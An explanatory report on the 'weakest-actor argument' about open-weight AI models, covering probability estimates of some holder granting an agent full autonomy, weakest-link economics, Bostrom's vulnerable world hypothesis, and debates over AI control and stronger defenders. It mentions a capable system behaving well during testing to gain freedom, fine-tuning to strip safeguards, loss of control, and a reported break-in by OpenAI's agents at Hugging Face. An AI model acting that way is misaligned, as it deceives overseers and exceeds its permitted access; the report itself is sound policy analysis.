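# The weakest-actor argument about open-weight AI and full autonomy

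## What the weakest-actor argument claims

The weakest-actor argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI) models that anyone can download and run. It holds that once enough people have a copy of a capable model, at least one of them will let it act entirely on its own, with money to spend and tools that affect the outside world. The danger to everyone then depends much more on whoever is least careful with a copy than on the developer's caution or the typical user's habits. The argument bears on developers' decisions about whether to publish each new model, and critics dispute several of its steps.

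### One model, two ways of using it

A model of this kind is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on data. The developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or publish them. An open-weight model has public weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Many people call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that this label is usually too generous, because most developers withhold their training data and training software.

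Suppose a company offers a model as a service and also releases its weights, and the owner of a small online shop wants the model to answer customers and reorder stock. If she uses the service, every request passes through the company's computers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) lists what a developer can do in that position: update the safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, revoke a customer's access, or shut the whole system down. If she downloads the weights and runs them on her own machine, the company can do none of this and probably won't know that she has a copy.

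Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it offered as a service. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. OpenAI could stop supporting that model, but copies already in circulation would keep working.

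The contrast is a little less clear-cut in practice. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can also close accounts, and Tse and colleagues noted that some closed services let customers retrain a model in ways that override its safeguards. The two routes differ most after someone notices a problem. A customer expelled from a closed service loses access to that model, but a customer expelled by a host of an open-weight model can switch to another host or download the weights.

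In this report, a "holder" is a person or organisation that has a copy of the weights and decides how to run it. The shop owner becomes a holder when she downloads the model. While she is only a customer of the company's service, the company is the holder.

A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. To get work out of it, the shop owner needs a scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and continue without prompting. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, uses "scaffold" for all the fixed code around the weights, including the standing instructions and the code that turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file or running a program. A model with such a scaffold is an AI agent. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that plans towards goals, adapts over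 many steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

The holder of a model decides how little oversight it gets. A full grant is a holder's decision to let a model run unsupervised, with money it can spend and tools that act on the world. The definition requires all three conditions, but it does not require bad intentions. A shop owner has not made a full grant if she approves each order before it goes out, or if her agent can write to suppliers but cannot pay them. She makes one when she connects the agent to the shop's bank account, gives it a browser and an email address, and goes on holiday without asking anybody to check on it. With the weak models of a few years ago, this would mainly have put the shop at risk.

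### The argument in steps

Andrew Dickson stated the core of the argument in "We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models", a 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. He wrote that it appeared likely that "any use of AI agents that is possible will be attempted at least ...", and he made no exception for the most destructive uses. The argument and its premises are as follows.

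1. Many people and organisations hold the model.
2. Each holder decides alone how much autonomy, money and access to tools the model gets.
3. Holders differ in how careful they are and in what they want.
4. So, sooner or later, at least one holder will make a full grant.
5. One full grant to a sufficiently capable model can harm everyone, including people who never touched it.
6. So the least careful holder sets the level of risk for everyone.

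Few people dispute that popular open-weight models have many holders, but it is harder to know how many of them could run a capable agent. Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Downloads can overstate the number of holders, since one organisation may download the same files hundreds of times. The variety of holders matters as much as their number. Tse and colleagues sorted them into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's, and observed that a release reaches all four groups at once, with no way to exclude some of them.

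Each holder decides alone because each has their own copy of the model. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests and publish filters alongside it, but a holder can leave the filters out. Removing the refusals takes slightly more effort, usually a round of further training known as fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of open-weight text models that people had fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this. But a single competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everybody else. The shop owner doesn't need to remove any safeguards to grant the model full autonomy, since a model wouldn't refuse to reorder stock.

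Her case shows that the argument covers more than holders who want to do harm. Some want money or an advantage over a rival and find supervision slow, and others are curious to see what the model will do. Dickson's follow-up post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...*, faulted published forecasts for leaving out open models. In it, Dickson expected all of these kinds of holder: hostile states with access to open models, owners who run agents without safeguards in financial markets or in cyberattacks, and people who give up control on purpose, as the anonymous creator of the 2023 experiment ChaosGPT did. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on policy for open-weight models, also warns that the risk "isn't limited to intentional misuse".

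The argument differs considerably for malicious and careless holders. Holders who want mass casualties are rare, but they need only a capable, obedient model, because they supply the aim themselves. Careless holders are common, but their carelessness ends in disaster only if the model does something terrible that nobody asked for. Researchers call the extreme version of this loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The report describes two ways a system might come to use its abilities against human control. Somebody could design it to, or technical faults could produce behaviour that nobody intended. These correspond roughly to malicious and careless holders. An estimate of how likely the argument's conclusion is should therefore not combine the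 large number of careless holders with the weaker requirements for the model that apply to malicious ones.

The fourth step, that someone will make a full grant, depends on how a large number of small chances add up. The fifth depends on what the model can do. In the 2025 post, Dickson argued that once models can work on long tasks unaided and do AI research to improve themselves, a single loss of control anywhere could be catastrophic for the whole world. Most models that people download are nowhere near that capable. *Beyond the Binary* points out that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face, some are about 400 times larger than others. The smallest would probably be too weak to cause a catastrophe even with a full grant. The argument is about models at or near the top of the range, now or in the next few years, and it is weaker the further open models trail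 the best closed ones.

Experts disagree about the danger even for very capable models. When the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because of its severity. The report put the necessary abilities well beyond the systems of that time. That assessment is dated because AI has advanced quickly since, but the experts disagreed about more than how soon those abilities would arrive.

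### Three claims inside the argument

The weakest-actor argument contains at least three claims that need different evidence, though its supporters and critics often treat them as one.

One of the three claims is a prediction that somebody will make a full grant. It is the most modest and the easiest to believe. Dickson's sentence about every possible use is a prediction of this kind, about what holders will try. In a follow-up post he went further, writing that once open models reach the abilities that make leading developers fear for their control over their own models, loss of control will be "essentially guaranteed in open models", because some people will run them with few safeguards or hand over autonomy deliberately. That is a prediction about outcomes. An agent with a full grant might waste its money on useless subscriptions, get stuck on a login page and stop, or do what its owner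 wanted. However many holders there are, predicting loss of control also requires a premise about how models behave when nobody is watching.

Another claim is that the least careful holder sets the level of risk for everyone. Economists call this a weakest-link case, in which everyone's outcome depends on the least effort anyone makes, as the lowest stretch of a dyke decides whether an island floods. This is a strong claim to make about AI, because it requires that nobody else's care can make up for one holder's lack of it, and that the least careful holder has the means to do serious damage. But a bank can still freeze a payment made by the shop owner's agent, and an email provider can block its account. A reckless student with one rented machine may also be less dangerous than a fairly prudent company with ten thousand. Somebody could accept the prediction and still think that the danger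 depends on how many holders are careless, or on how well everyone else defends themselves. The claim about risk doesn't depend on the prediction either. If only a dozen laboratories held a model and all of them were cautious, the least careful would still set the level of risk, but that level might be low.

The third claim is that developers must judge a release as if someone had already given the model the greatest power it could be given. Because this is a norm, facts about holders can't establish it without some view of how much risk is acceptable and what the release is worth. The case for it rests largely on irreversibility. A developer that misjudges its customers can change its terms of service, but it loses that option once it has published the weights. It therefore has a reason to plan for the worst holder even if it doubts that such a holder exists.

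Part of the rule is already standard advice. Tse and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, advised developers to assess an open-weight model by the abilities a well-resourced outsider could bring out with further training, and to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. They concluded that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its weights are to be public. But they applied this reasoning only to misuse and accidents. They deliberately left out loss of control because, they said, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and they promised to add it if such evidence appeared. In effect, they assume the worst about a model's abilities but not, for now, about how much autonomy people will give it. A defender of the weakest-actor argument would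 reply that such evidence may arrive only with the harm, after the weights are out. That is a fair point about timing, but it would count equally against releasing almost anything powerful.

In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer rated Beam's loss-of-control risk as "Limited" because it found no material erosion of certain properties, including monitorability (the ability to audit what the model has done) and evaluability (the ability to measure its behaviour before release). Its framework allows for a rating of "Critical" if a model resists correction to the point where operators can no longer observe, steer or stop it. These tests suit an operator who wants to stay in control, but the weakest actor never opens the log, so it makes little difference to them how readable it is. The developer also tested whether the model attempts misaligned actions when it has the opportunity,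 which is more relevant to careless operators, provided that nobody retrains the model afterwards.

Zhang took a different approach to the worst case, asking developers to specify in advance which adversary they have in mind. The profile covers technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. This is a useful alternative to vague talk of "bad actors", and developers who adopt it no longer have to imagine a holder with unlimited means. However, all six attributes describe what an adversary can do, and none describes how careful a person is. The profile would also leave out the shop owner on holiday, because she is not an adversary.

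A developer who adopts the rule in full still has to decide what to compare the worst case with. The usual answer is marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what people could already do without it. If a similar model is already public, the most reckless user imaginable already has access to it, and the new release may add very little. Tse and colleagues accept that reasoning for a single release but warn that small additions can accumulate over many releases that each looked acceptable at the time. Dickson accepts the prediction and much of the claim about the level of risk, but does not conclude that developers should stop publishing. He calls open-source software one of humanity's most important public goods and states at the top of his posts that he does not support regulating open-source AI today.

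## The case that some holder will grant an AI everything

A short calculation supports the prediction that somebody will eventually make a full grant. Its inputs are N, the number of holders able to make a full grant with a given model, and p, the probability that a given holder makes one over a stated period. People who favour open release can accept the calculation but dispute the inputs.

### How small chances add up

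Suppose for now that every holder has the same p and that each decides independently of the others. One holder refrains with probability 1 − p. Two holders both refrain with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one holder makes a full grant, so the probability of that, P, is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 100,000 over a year, almost nobody makes a full grant. A researcher who questioned 10,000 holders would probably not find one who had. But the chance that at least one holder makes a full grant rises as N grows.

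| Holders (N) | Chance of at least one full grant in the year (P) | Expected number of full grants |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | practically 100% | 30 |

When p is small, P reaches 95% at about 3/p holders. P is 95% when (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so N is about 3/p. A p of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 holders, and a p of 1 in a million needs about 3 million. P reaches 50% at about 0.7/p holders.

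Statisticians also use the rule in reverse. If a researcher examines 10,000 holders and finds no full grant, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below 3 in 10,000. That limit still allows about 90 full grants among 300,000 holders. Finding no full grants in a sample is therefore weak evidence that there are none among all holders.

The length of the period matters as much as the number of holders. If p stays the same from year to year, 60,000 holders over five years carry the same risk as 300,000 over one. The developer can't end the period early once the weights are public, although holders will presumably move to better models eventually.

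In a footnote to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the general result that when many actors each have some independent probability of acting alone, the chance that at least one acts approaches certainty as their number grows. He connects this with the unilateralist's curse, which adds that well-meaning actors can misjudge what they are doing, but the result holds whatever the motive. It depends on two conditions. Holders must decide more or less independently, since people who share habits or software behave like a smaller group. New holders also can't keep getting more careful, or P may level off well short of 100%.

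### Careful holders and reckless ones

Real holders don't share a single p. If holder 1 has probability p₁, holder 2 has p₂ and so on, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If 100,000 careful holders each have a 1 in 10 million chance of making a full grant in a year, P, the chance that at least one of them does, is about 1%. If 100 reckless holders each have a 5% chance, the probability that all of them refrain is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so P is about 99.4%. With both groups combined, P is still about 99.4%, although only about one holder in a thousand is reckless.

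If the careful group doubles to 200,000, P rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If the reckless group shrinks to 50, P falls to about 92%. With ten reckless holders left it is still about 41%, and it reaches 1% only when none remain. P therefore depends far more on the number of reckless holders than on the total, so a download count is of little use for estimating P unless one also knows who is downloading.

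The typical holder is an equally poor guide. An analyst who interviewed a typical member of this population would put p at 1 in 10 million, apply it to everyone and predict a 1% chance of a full grant. The average p is about 1 in 20,000, some five hundred times higher, because a few reckless holders raise it. Using that average in the simple formula gives nearly the right answer. But the average is hard to estimate by sampling, since a random survey of 1,000 holders has a 37% chance of missing the reckless group.

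These numbers are illustrative, but the distribution they describe is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts the many users who won't remove a model's safeguards with a highly motivated malicious minority. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is good evidence that wide release reaches people who will do things nearly everyone condemns, but weaker evidence that someone will grant an AI full autonomy, because making an illegal image doesn't require giving up control.

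A developer weighing a release would therefore want to know which people would be delayed if it kept the weights private. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, measures delay separately for each actor and allows for adversaries who find a substitute on their own. In the example above, withholding a model would be nearly useless if it delayed only the careful holders, but very valuable if it stopped the reckless hundred, unless they already had something as good.

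### More holders after the first grant

When P is already close to 100%, adding holders barely raises it but still raises the expected number of full grants. In the table, going from 300,000 to 3 million holders adds five percentage points to P and multiplies the expected number of grants by ten. In the mixed population, doubling the reckless group from 100 to 200 raises P from 99.4% to above 99.99% and the expected number of grants from five to ten.

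If each full grant has some probability q of ending in catastrophe, every additional grant adds risk unless the first was already certain to cause one. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000 and the grants are independent. Five grants then carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, 50 carry about 5%, and 3,000 carry 95%. The 3/p rule applies again, with p × q in place of p.

This weakens the common argument that one more release or another million holders can't make things worse because somebody will hand over control anyway. That argument works only if q is close to one, so that the first grant settles the outcome, or close to zero, so that no number of grants does much harm. For values in between, the number of holders still matters long after a first full grant is nearly certain.

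### The weakest link among many

The claim that the least careful holder sets the level of risk for everyone comes from a wider economic theory of shared effort. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian draws on a 1983 analysis by Jack Hirshleifer to describe three ways individual efforts can combine, using the example of a walled city. If the strength of the wall depends on all the builders' combined work, the city is a total-effort case. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, it is a weakest-link case. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, it is a best-shot case, and one excellent builder can protect everybody.

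Varian, who was mainly interested in computer systems, then asked how much effort self-interested people would choose to make. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest stretch of the wall, so everyone builds only to the height chosen by the person with the least to gain from the wall relative to the effort of building it. The same reasoning gives careful holders of AI a reason to relax. A company that expects others to run agents unsupervised may see little public benefit in supervising its own. But its own bank account is still at risk, so it has a private reason to be careful that Varian's builders lack.

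Varian shows that adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort easy. Adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort hard. If the members are identical, a weakest-link system is equally reliable at any size.

That last result seems to contradict the formula for P, which rises with N even when every holder has the same p. But Varian's identical builders all do exactly the same amount of work, whereas holders with the same p have only the same probability of acting, so some will act by chance while others don't. A larger group can therefore be riskier because its members differ or because it has more chances for someone to act. Open release adds a good deal of both kinds of risk.

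In a simple model, the lowest level of care among holders falls quickly as their number grows. Each holder has a score for care, from 0 (hands over everything) to 1 (approves every action), and scores are spread evenly across that range. The chance that one holder scores above some level x is 1 − x, and the chance that all N do is (1 − x)^N, the same expression as before with x in place of p. Adding up this chance over every x from 0 to 1 gives the expected lowest score, 1/(N + 1). That is 0.5 for a single holder, 0.1 for nine, 0.01 for 99 and about one in a million for a million holders.

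This result depends on the assumption that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose they are instead spread evenly from 0.3 to 1, because everyone has some fear of losing their savings or of the law. The expected minimum is then 0.3 + 0.7/(N + 1), and the least careful of a million holders is hardly less careful than the least careful of a thousand. The argument therefore requires that care has no minimum, or one so low that someone near it would still grant an AI everything. Bostrom defends a similar claim. He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that, for any action, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it.

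Only some parts of the weakest-actor argument describe weakest-link problems. Preventing full grants is a weakest-link problem because even the least careful holder must refrain, and everyone else's restraint can't undo one person's decision. Removing safeguards is a best-shot problem from the attackers' side because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one modified copy can reach a great many people.

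The least careful holder decides whether a full grant takes place, but doesn't alone decide how much harm follows. That depends mostly on the model's abilities, the money and computing power behind it, and the people who try to stop it. Defence has elements of all three cases. Banks that watch for strange payments add to one another's protection, a researcher who finds and fixes a flaw can protect everyone who installs the fix, and a company that never installs it stays open to attack.

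Varian also modelled a contest between an attacker and a defender whose outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender has lower costs relative to what it stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to deter him. If the attacker has the better ratio, he keeps up the pressure and the defender must do everything it can. This result is encouraging when the attacker wants a modest profit from a scam, but much less so when he values destruction for its own sake, since a very large prize makes almost any effort worthwhile.

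He also examined legal liability and found that, in the weakest-link case, making people pay for every failure doesn't in general produce the best level of effort. A negligence rule can, because people pay only if they fell short of a set standard of care. Such a rule might well persuade the shop owner to have someone check on her agent while she is away, but it wouldn't deter a holder whom no court can find or who doesn't mind being caught.

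### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent illegal acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with some not minding being caught. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

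Bostrom's main thought experiment begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would be enough. Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if a government bans nuclear physics, somebody leaks the idea or a scientist abroad rediscovers it. Nobody can remove glass and metal from the economy. Before long, nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what would happen destroy many cities.

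Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, though he offers no measurement. In a world of 8 billion, that would be at least 8,000 people. If holders of an open model resembled the general population, then at a rate of one in a million, a million holders would include one such person on average, and 3 million would have a 95% chance of including at least one. These people would still need the skill and equipment to run a dangerous agent.

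In the easy nukes world, destroying civilisation takes hundreds of bombers, but they don't have to know of each other. Bostrom adds that the number needed falls as each act becomes more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could release a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. On this view, an AI model should be judged by how much harm one holder could do with the effort they are likely to make.

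Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from these technologies by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would require one destroyer or thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number therefore helps only if the technology requires more people than remain but no more than there were before. On a logarithmic scale, halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, so if the possibilities span three to six such ranges, the risk falls by between 10% and 5%, in line with his estimate.

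Careless holders fit better under another vulnerability in Bostrom's paper, Type-2b, than in the residual. In a Type-2b case, very many people with ordinary motives each do slight damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom suspects that a gain of under 1% of annual income might tempt half of humanity into an action with ruinous combined effects. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online essay, gives an AI example in which an open-source agent can pay for its own computing and make a modest profit when told to earn as much as possible. If returns were good enough, people would have a strong incentive to start huge numbers of these agents, and the internet would fill with the by-products of their schemes. This is a total-effort problem in which the most reckless person hardly matters, so a policy aimed only at that person would miss the cause.

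### Three replies to Bostrom

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously. He names a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even under present institutions. Nielsen first thought that physics and the level of technology determined whether cheap recipes for ruin exist, but he came to think that this also depends on chance features of the surrounding world. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets, and fire is far less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials and fire brigades.

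A real objection to using easy nukes as a model for AI is that the harm an AI can do depends on the defenses it meets. A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery would destroy a city whatever the city did, while a hostile agent has to get through passwords, payment checks and human suspicion. So q, the chance that a full grant ends in catastrophe, isn't a fixed property of the weights. The same model might be dangerous one year and nearly harmless a few years later, once people have fixed the flaws it could exploit. But repairs can lag, and a holder who combines an old model with new tools may make it more dangerous than it was at release.

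Nielsen disputes a different reply to the thought experiment, that if easy nukes were possible they would already have happened. That reasoning works for chance events, but he says it fails for discoveries because people with a deep understanding of a subject don't search at random. He recounts how the weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that anyone with plutonium oxide could easily make a crude bomb, and how a physicist who read the interview carried out the design. The scarcity of the material protected the public. Anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model, so the scarce ingredient is the computing power to run them, which anyone can rent.

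The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom pays little attention to what makes someone a member of the residual. He warns against treating it as a fixed list of people and suggests that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise a significant fraction of its members. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution destroys her faith in humanity. If Ćirković is right, deradicalisation could shrink the group, while the mass surveillance that Bostrom considers as a remedy could enlarge it. His evidence is mostly a novel and older scholarship on totalitarianism, so the size of the effect remains a guess. He is still right that p can change, and the formula allows for it. But where one success is enough, shrinking the group gives little protection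 until it is very small.

Ćirković's view that even Bostrom's most extreme cases probably require a minimum number of people to act together is more directly relevant to AI. Requiring several separate full grants is a weak barrier. If three are expected, the chance of five or more is about 18%, but if thirty are expected it is practically 100%. Requiring cooperation is a much stronger barrier, because would-be destroyers have to find each other, trust each other and avoid the police. Capable agents could lower it, since one person with many copies of a competent model might not need accomplices. Whether agents can replace a skilled team in a laboratory or workshop depends on the models and can't be worked out from the formula for P.

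Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post that is neutral on whether to restrict open-weight models, replies that likely attackers are not very competent. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and most of the classic biological agents don't scale. On this view, AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments will react to the first small disaster. The post concedes that attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that no small disaster happens in between. It also exempts a hostile superintelligence from this reasoning, since one would try to avoid giving any warning. The reply is therefore strongest for malicious holders with mediocre tools, and it offers little reassurance about an AI agent that pursues its own aims.

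### The number of actors who can deploy

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues more cautiously for a similar conclusion about the number of actors in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand what power would let them do. He expects that once some actors can build such systems, a growing number will be able to unless someone actively prevents it. He also expects these actors to differ in beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be overconfident that their system is safe, or will tolerate more risk. Others may face no pressure from regulators or courts. The risk that some failure will occur therefore rises with the number of actors.

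He thinks the number of actors matters to the extent that safety requires caution and a sense of responsibility. If making these systems behave safely turns out to be easy, it will be easy for everybody, and having many actors may do little harm. He also considers the outcome an empirical question and points out that drug companies compete fiercely without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because law and markets have raised the minimum standard. Those pressures are harder to apply to holders of open weights than to a drug company with a factory and a licence.

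Carlsmith writes about actors who can create such systems, and he expects their number to grow. Publishing the weights shortens that process to the time a download takes, and it also changes who takes part. He considers that the least cautious developers may pull ahead because they spend less on safety, but notes that more responsible developers may also have more talent and resources. That link protects the public when a system is expensive to build, because most reckless people can't afford to try, but it does much less once somebody else has paid for the training.

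He also notes that a single deployment decision may add very little danger, while many uncoordinated systems together could cause a catastrophe that none would have caused alone. This resembles Bostrom's Type-2b case more than a single fatal grant, and it is another reason to count the grants that follow the first.

The same report gives a good reason to doubt that p is large for badly behaved systems. An AI that ignores instructions or misreads what people want is of little use, and Carlsmith expects even very incautious actors to test a system extensively before they deploy it. The shop owner wouldn't give an agent access to her bank account if it had ordered 4,000 umbrellas by mistake the week before. Carlsmith is concerned about systems that pass such tests. Good behaviour during testing doesn't show how a system will act in circumstances nobody tested, and a capable system might behave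 well to gain more freedom. Testing stops careless holders from trusting a model that fails in obvious ways, but months of reliable behaviour can lead them to stop checking.

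## Two opposing cases: stronger defenders and the benefits of wide access

One can accept that some holder of open weights will give a model full autonomy and still deny that the least careful holder sets the level of risk for everyone. Some researchers expect better-resourced actors with stronger models to contain any AI that a careless holder sets loose. Many technology companies think keeping weights private is the greater danger, because it would leave a few firms in control of a technology that everybody uses.

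### Stronger models in more careful hands

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people in nearly every field. Dickson wrote a critique of the scenario and, in the comments under it, asked Kokotajlo whether he really thought millions of developers working with open models would produce nothing significant by 2030. Dickson reproduced the exchange in a February 2026 post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*.

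Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't confident. He thought that in 2028 a minor laboratory might release an open-weight equivalent of the best model of February 2027. By then, he expected an "army of superintelligences" to be working in the economy and the military. With their help, the authorities would probably find any terrorists who used the open model to build a bioweapon. If a group made mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules that immune systems might not recognise, he thought the stronger systems would know how to stop it or at least limit the damage.

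His reply depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of the lag. If the longest task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, open models that trail by four months can manage tasks half as long. If AI systems took over AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would leave open models with tasks one-sixteenth as long. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in time stays constant, which is why Kokotajlo could expect open models to matter less as they improved.

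The reply is weaker for the years before such an acceleration. In the 2026 post, Dickson argued that leading models already gave some help with biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences did not yet exist. He cited tests in which the best closed models outscored virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Doing well on such a test is far from building a working weapon, but open models could become dangerous before closed ones are strong enough to protect everyone.

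Dickson also objected that finding every dangerous user would require a government to watch most users of open models around the world and to intervene by force in other countries. He compared this to a lighter version of the "high-tech panopticon", Bostrom's name for a system that monitors everybody continuously. *AI 2027* contains no such system, and Dickson doubted that any country could impose one on the others, even if it had the technology. This is a good objection to Kokotajlo's reliance on detection, but it is weaker against his reliance on limiting the damage, since a government can distribute vaccines or repair software without watching anybody.

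Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, made a more modest claim in a comment under *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*. He works on AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its operator. Dickson had complained that this research assumes operators want to stay in control. Shlegeris replied that he designs techniques for developers who want to use them, which doesn't require him to believe that every developer will.

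He then argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, keep their models aligned or under control, even while others run misaligned models without safeguards. The controlled models can defend against attacks by the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research. It's hard to dispute that this is better than a world where no developer takes such care, though that doesn't show that the defenders would win. The argument counts against a pure weakest-link view of the danger, because one actor's care can partly make up for another's carelessness.

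How much stronger defenders can make up for depends on the kind of harm. If the shop owner's agent ran out of control, it would have whatever was in the shop's account and perhaps one rented machine, while a large company could run thousands of copies of a better model against it. Another commenter under Dickson's post pointed out that open weights don't supply the computing power to run a model at scale, but added that clear instructions for a dangerous weapon, with some help when a laboratory step goes wrong, take only a trivial amount of computing. Stronger defenders should therefore do best against long campaigns that need many copies of a model, and worst against one person who needs only advice.

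### A few months of warning

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is also fairly relaxed about a takeover by open-weight AI, and he assumes less about the future than Kokotajlo does. In August 2026 he estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones and expected the gap to last. If developers learned to align closed models while open ones stayed dangerous, the closed models would have six months to warn people and prepare a strategy, and defenders would keep an advantage afterward. His argument is conditional because nobody yet knows how to align AI, which is also why he doesn't think hobbyists with open weights are about to ruin a situation that the big companies have under control.

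Alexander was among those who objected to OpenAI's original 2016 plan to be open. At the time, he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a leading laboratory. He is less worried now because he thinks people with an open model can use it but can't improve on it. That is true of improvements that require the largest training runs, but people do fine-tune open models for particular purposes, including to remove safeguards.

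Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the average gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI warned that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to the news site The Decoder.

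Whether a lead of a few months is enough depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose defenders start work when closed models first gain a dangerous ability. The table shows how many months holders of open models would have that ability before the defence was ready.

| Time the defence takes | Open models 12 months behind | 6 months behind | 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, such as repairing widely used software | 0 | 0 | 0 |
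| 6 months | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 24 months, such as developing and distributing a vaccine | 12 | 18 | 20 |

The shorter lag doesn't matter when the repair is quick, but it adds eight months of exposure when the defence takes two years. If a hundred reckless holders make five full grants of autonomy a year between them, as in the earlier example, twelve months of exposure would include about five grants and twenty months about eight. Defenders can shorten the exposure by starting before any model has the ability, which requires them to anticipate it.

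Alexander places more weight on politics than on the lead. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but readily overreacts after them, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. He concludes that people worried about AI should use their political influence on prevention only where the first small disaster would come too late, as he thinks it would with a hostile superintelligence.

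Alexander doesn't think the same of criminals who use open models for hacking. He expects them to do billions of dollars of damage, and everyone to panic and ban open-weight AI long before the internet collapses. He finds bioterrorism scarier, but he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which makes an early warning more likely. He also thinks the hacking alone would get people's attention.

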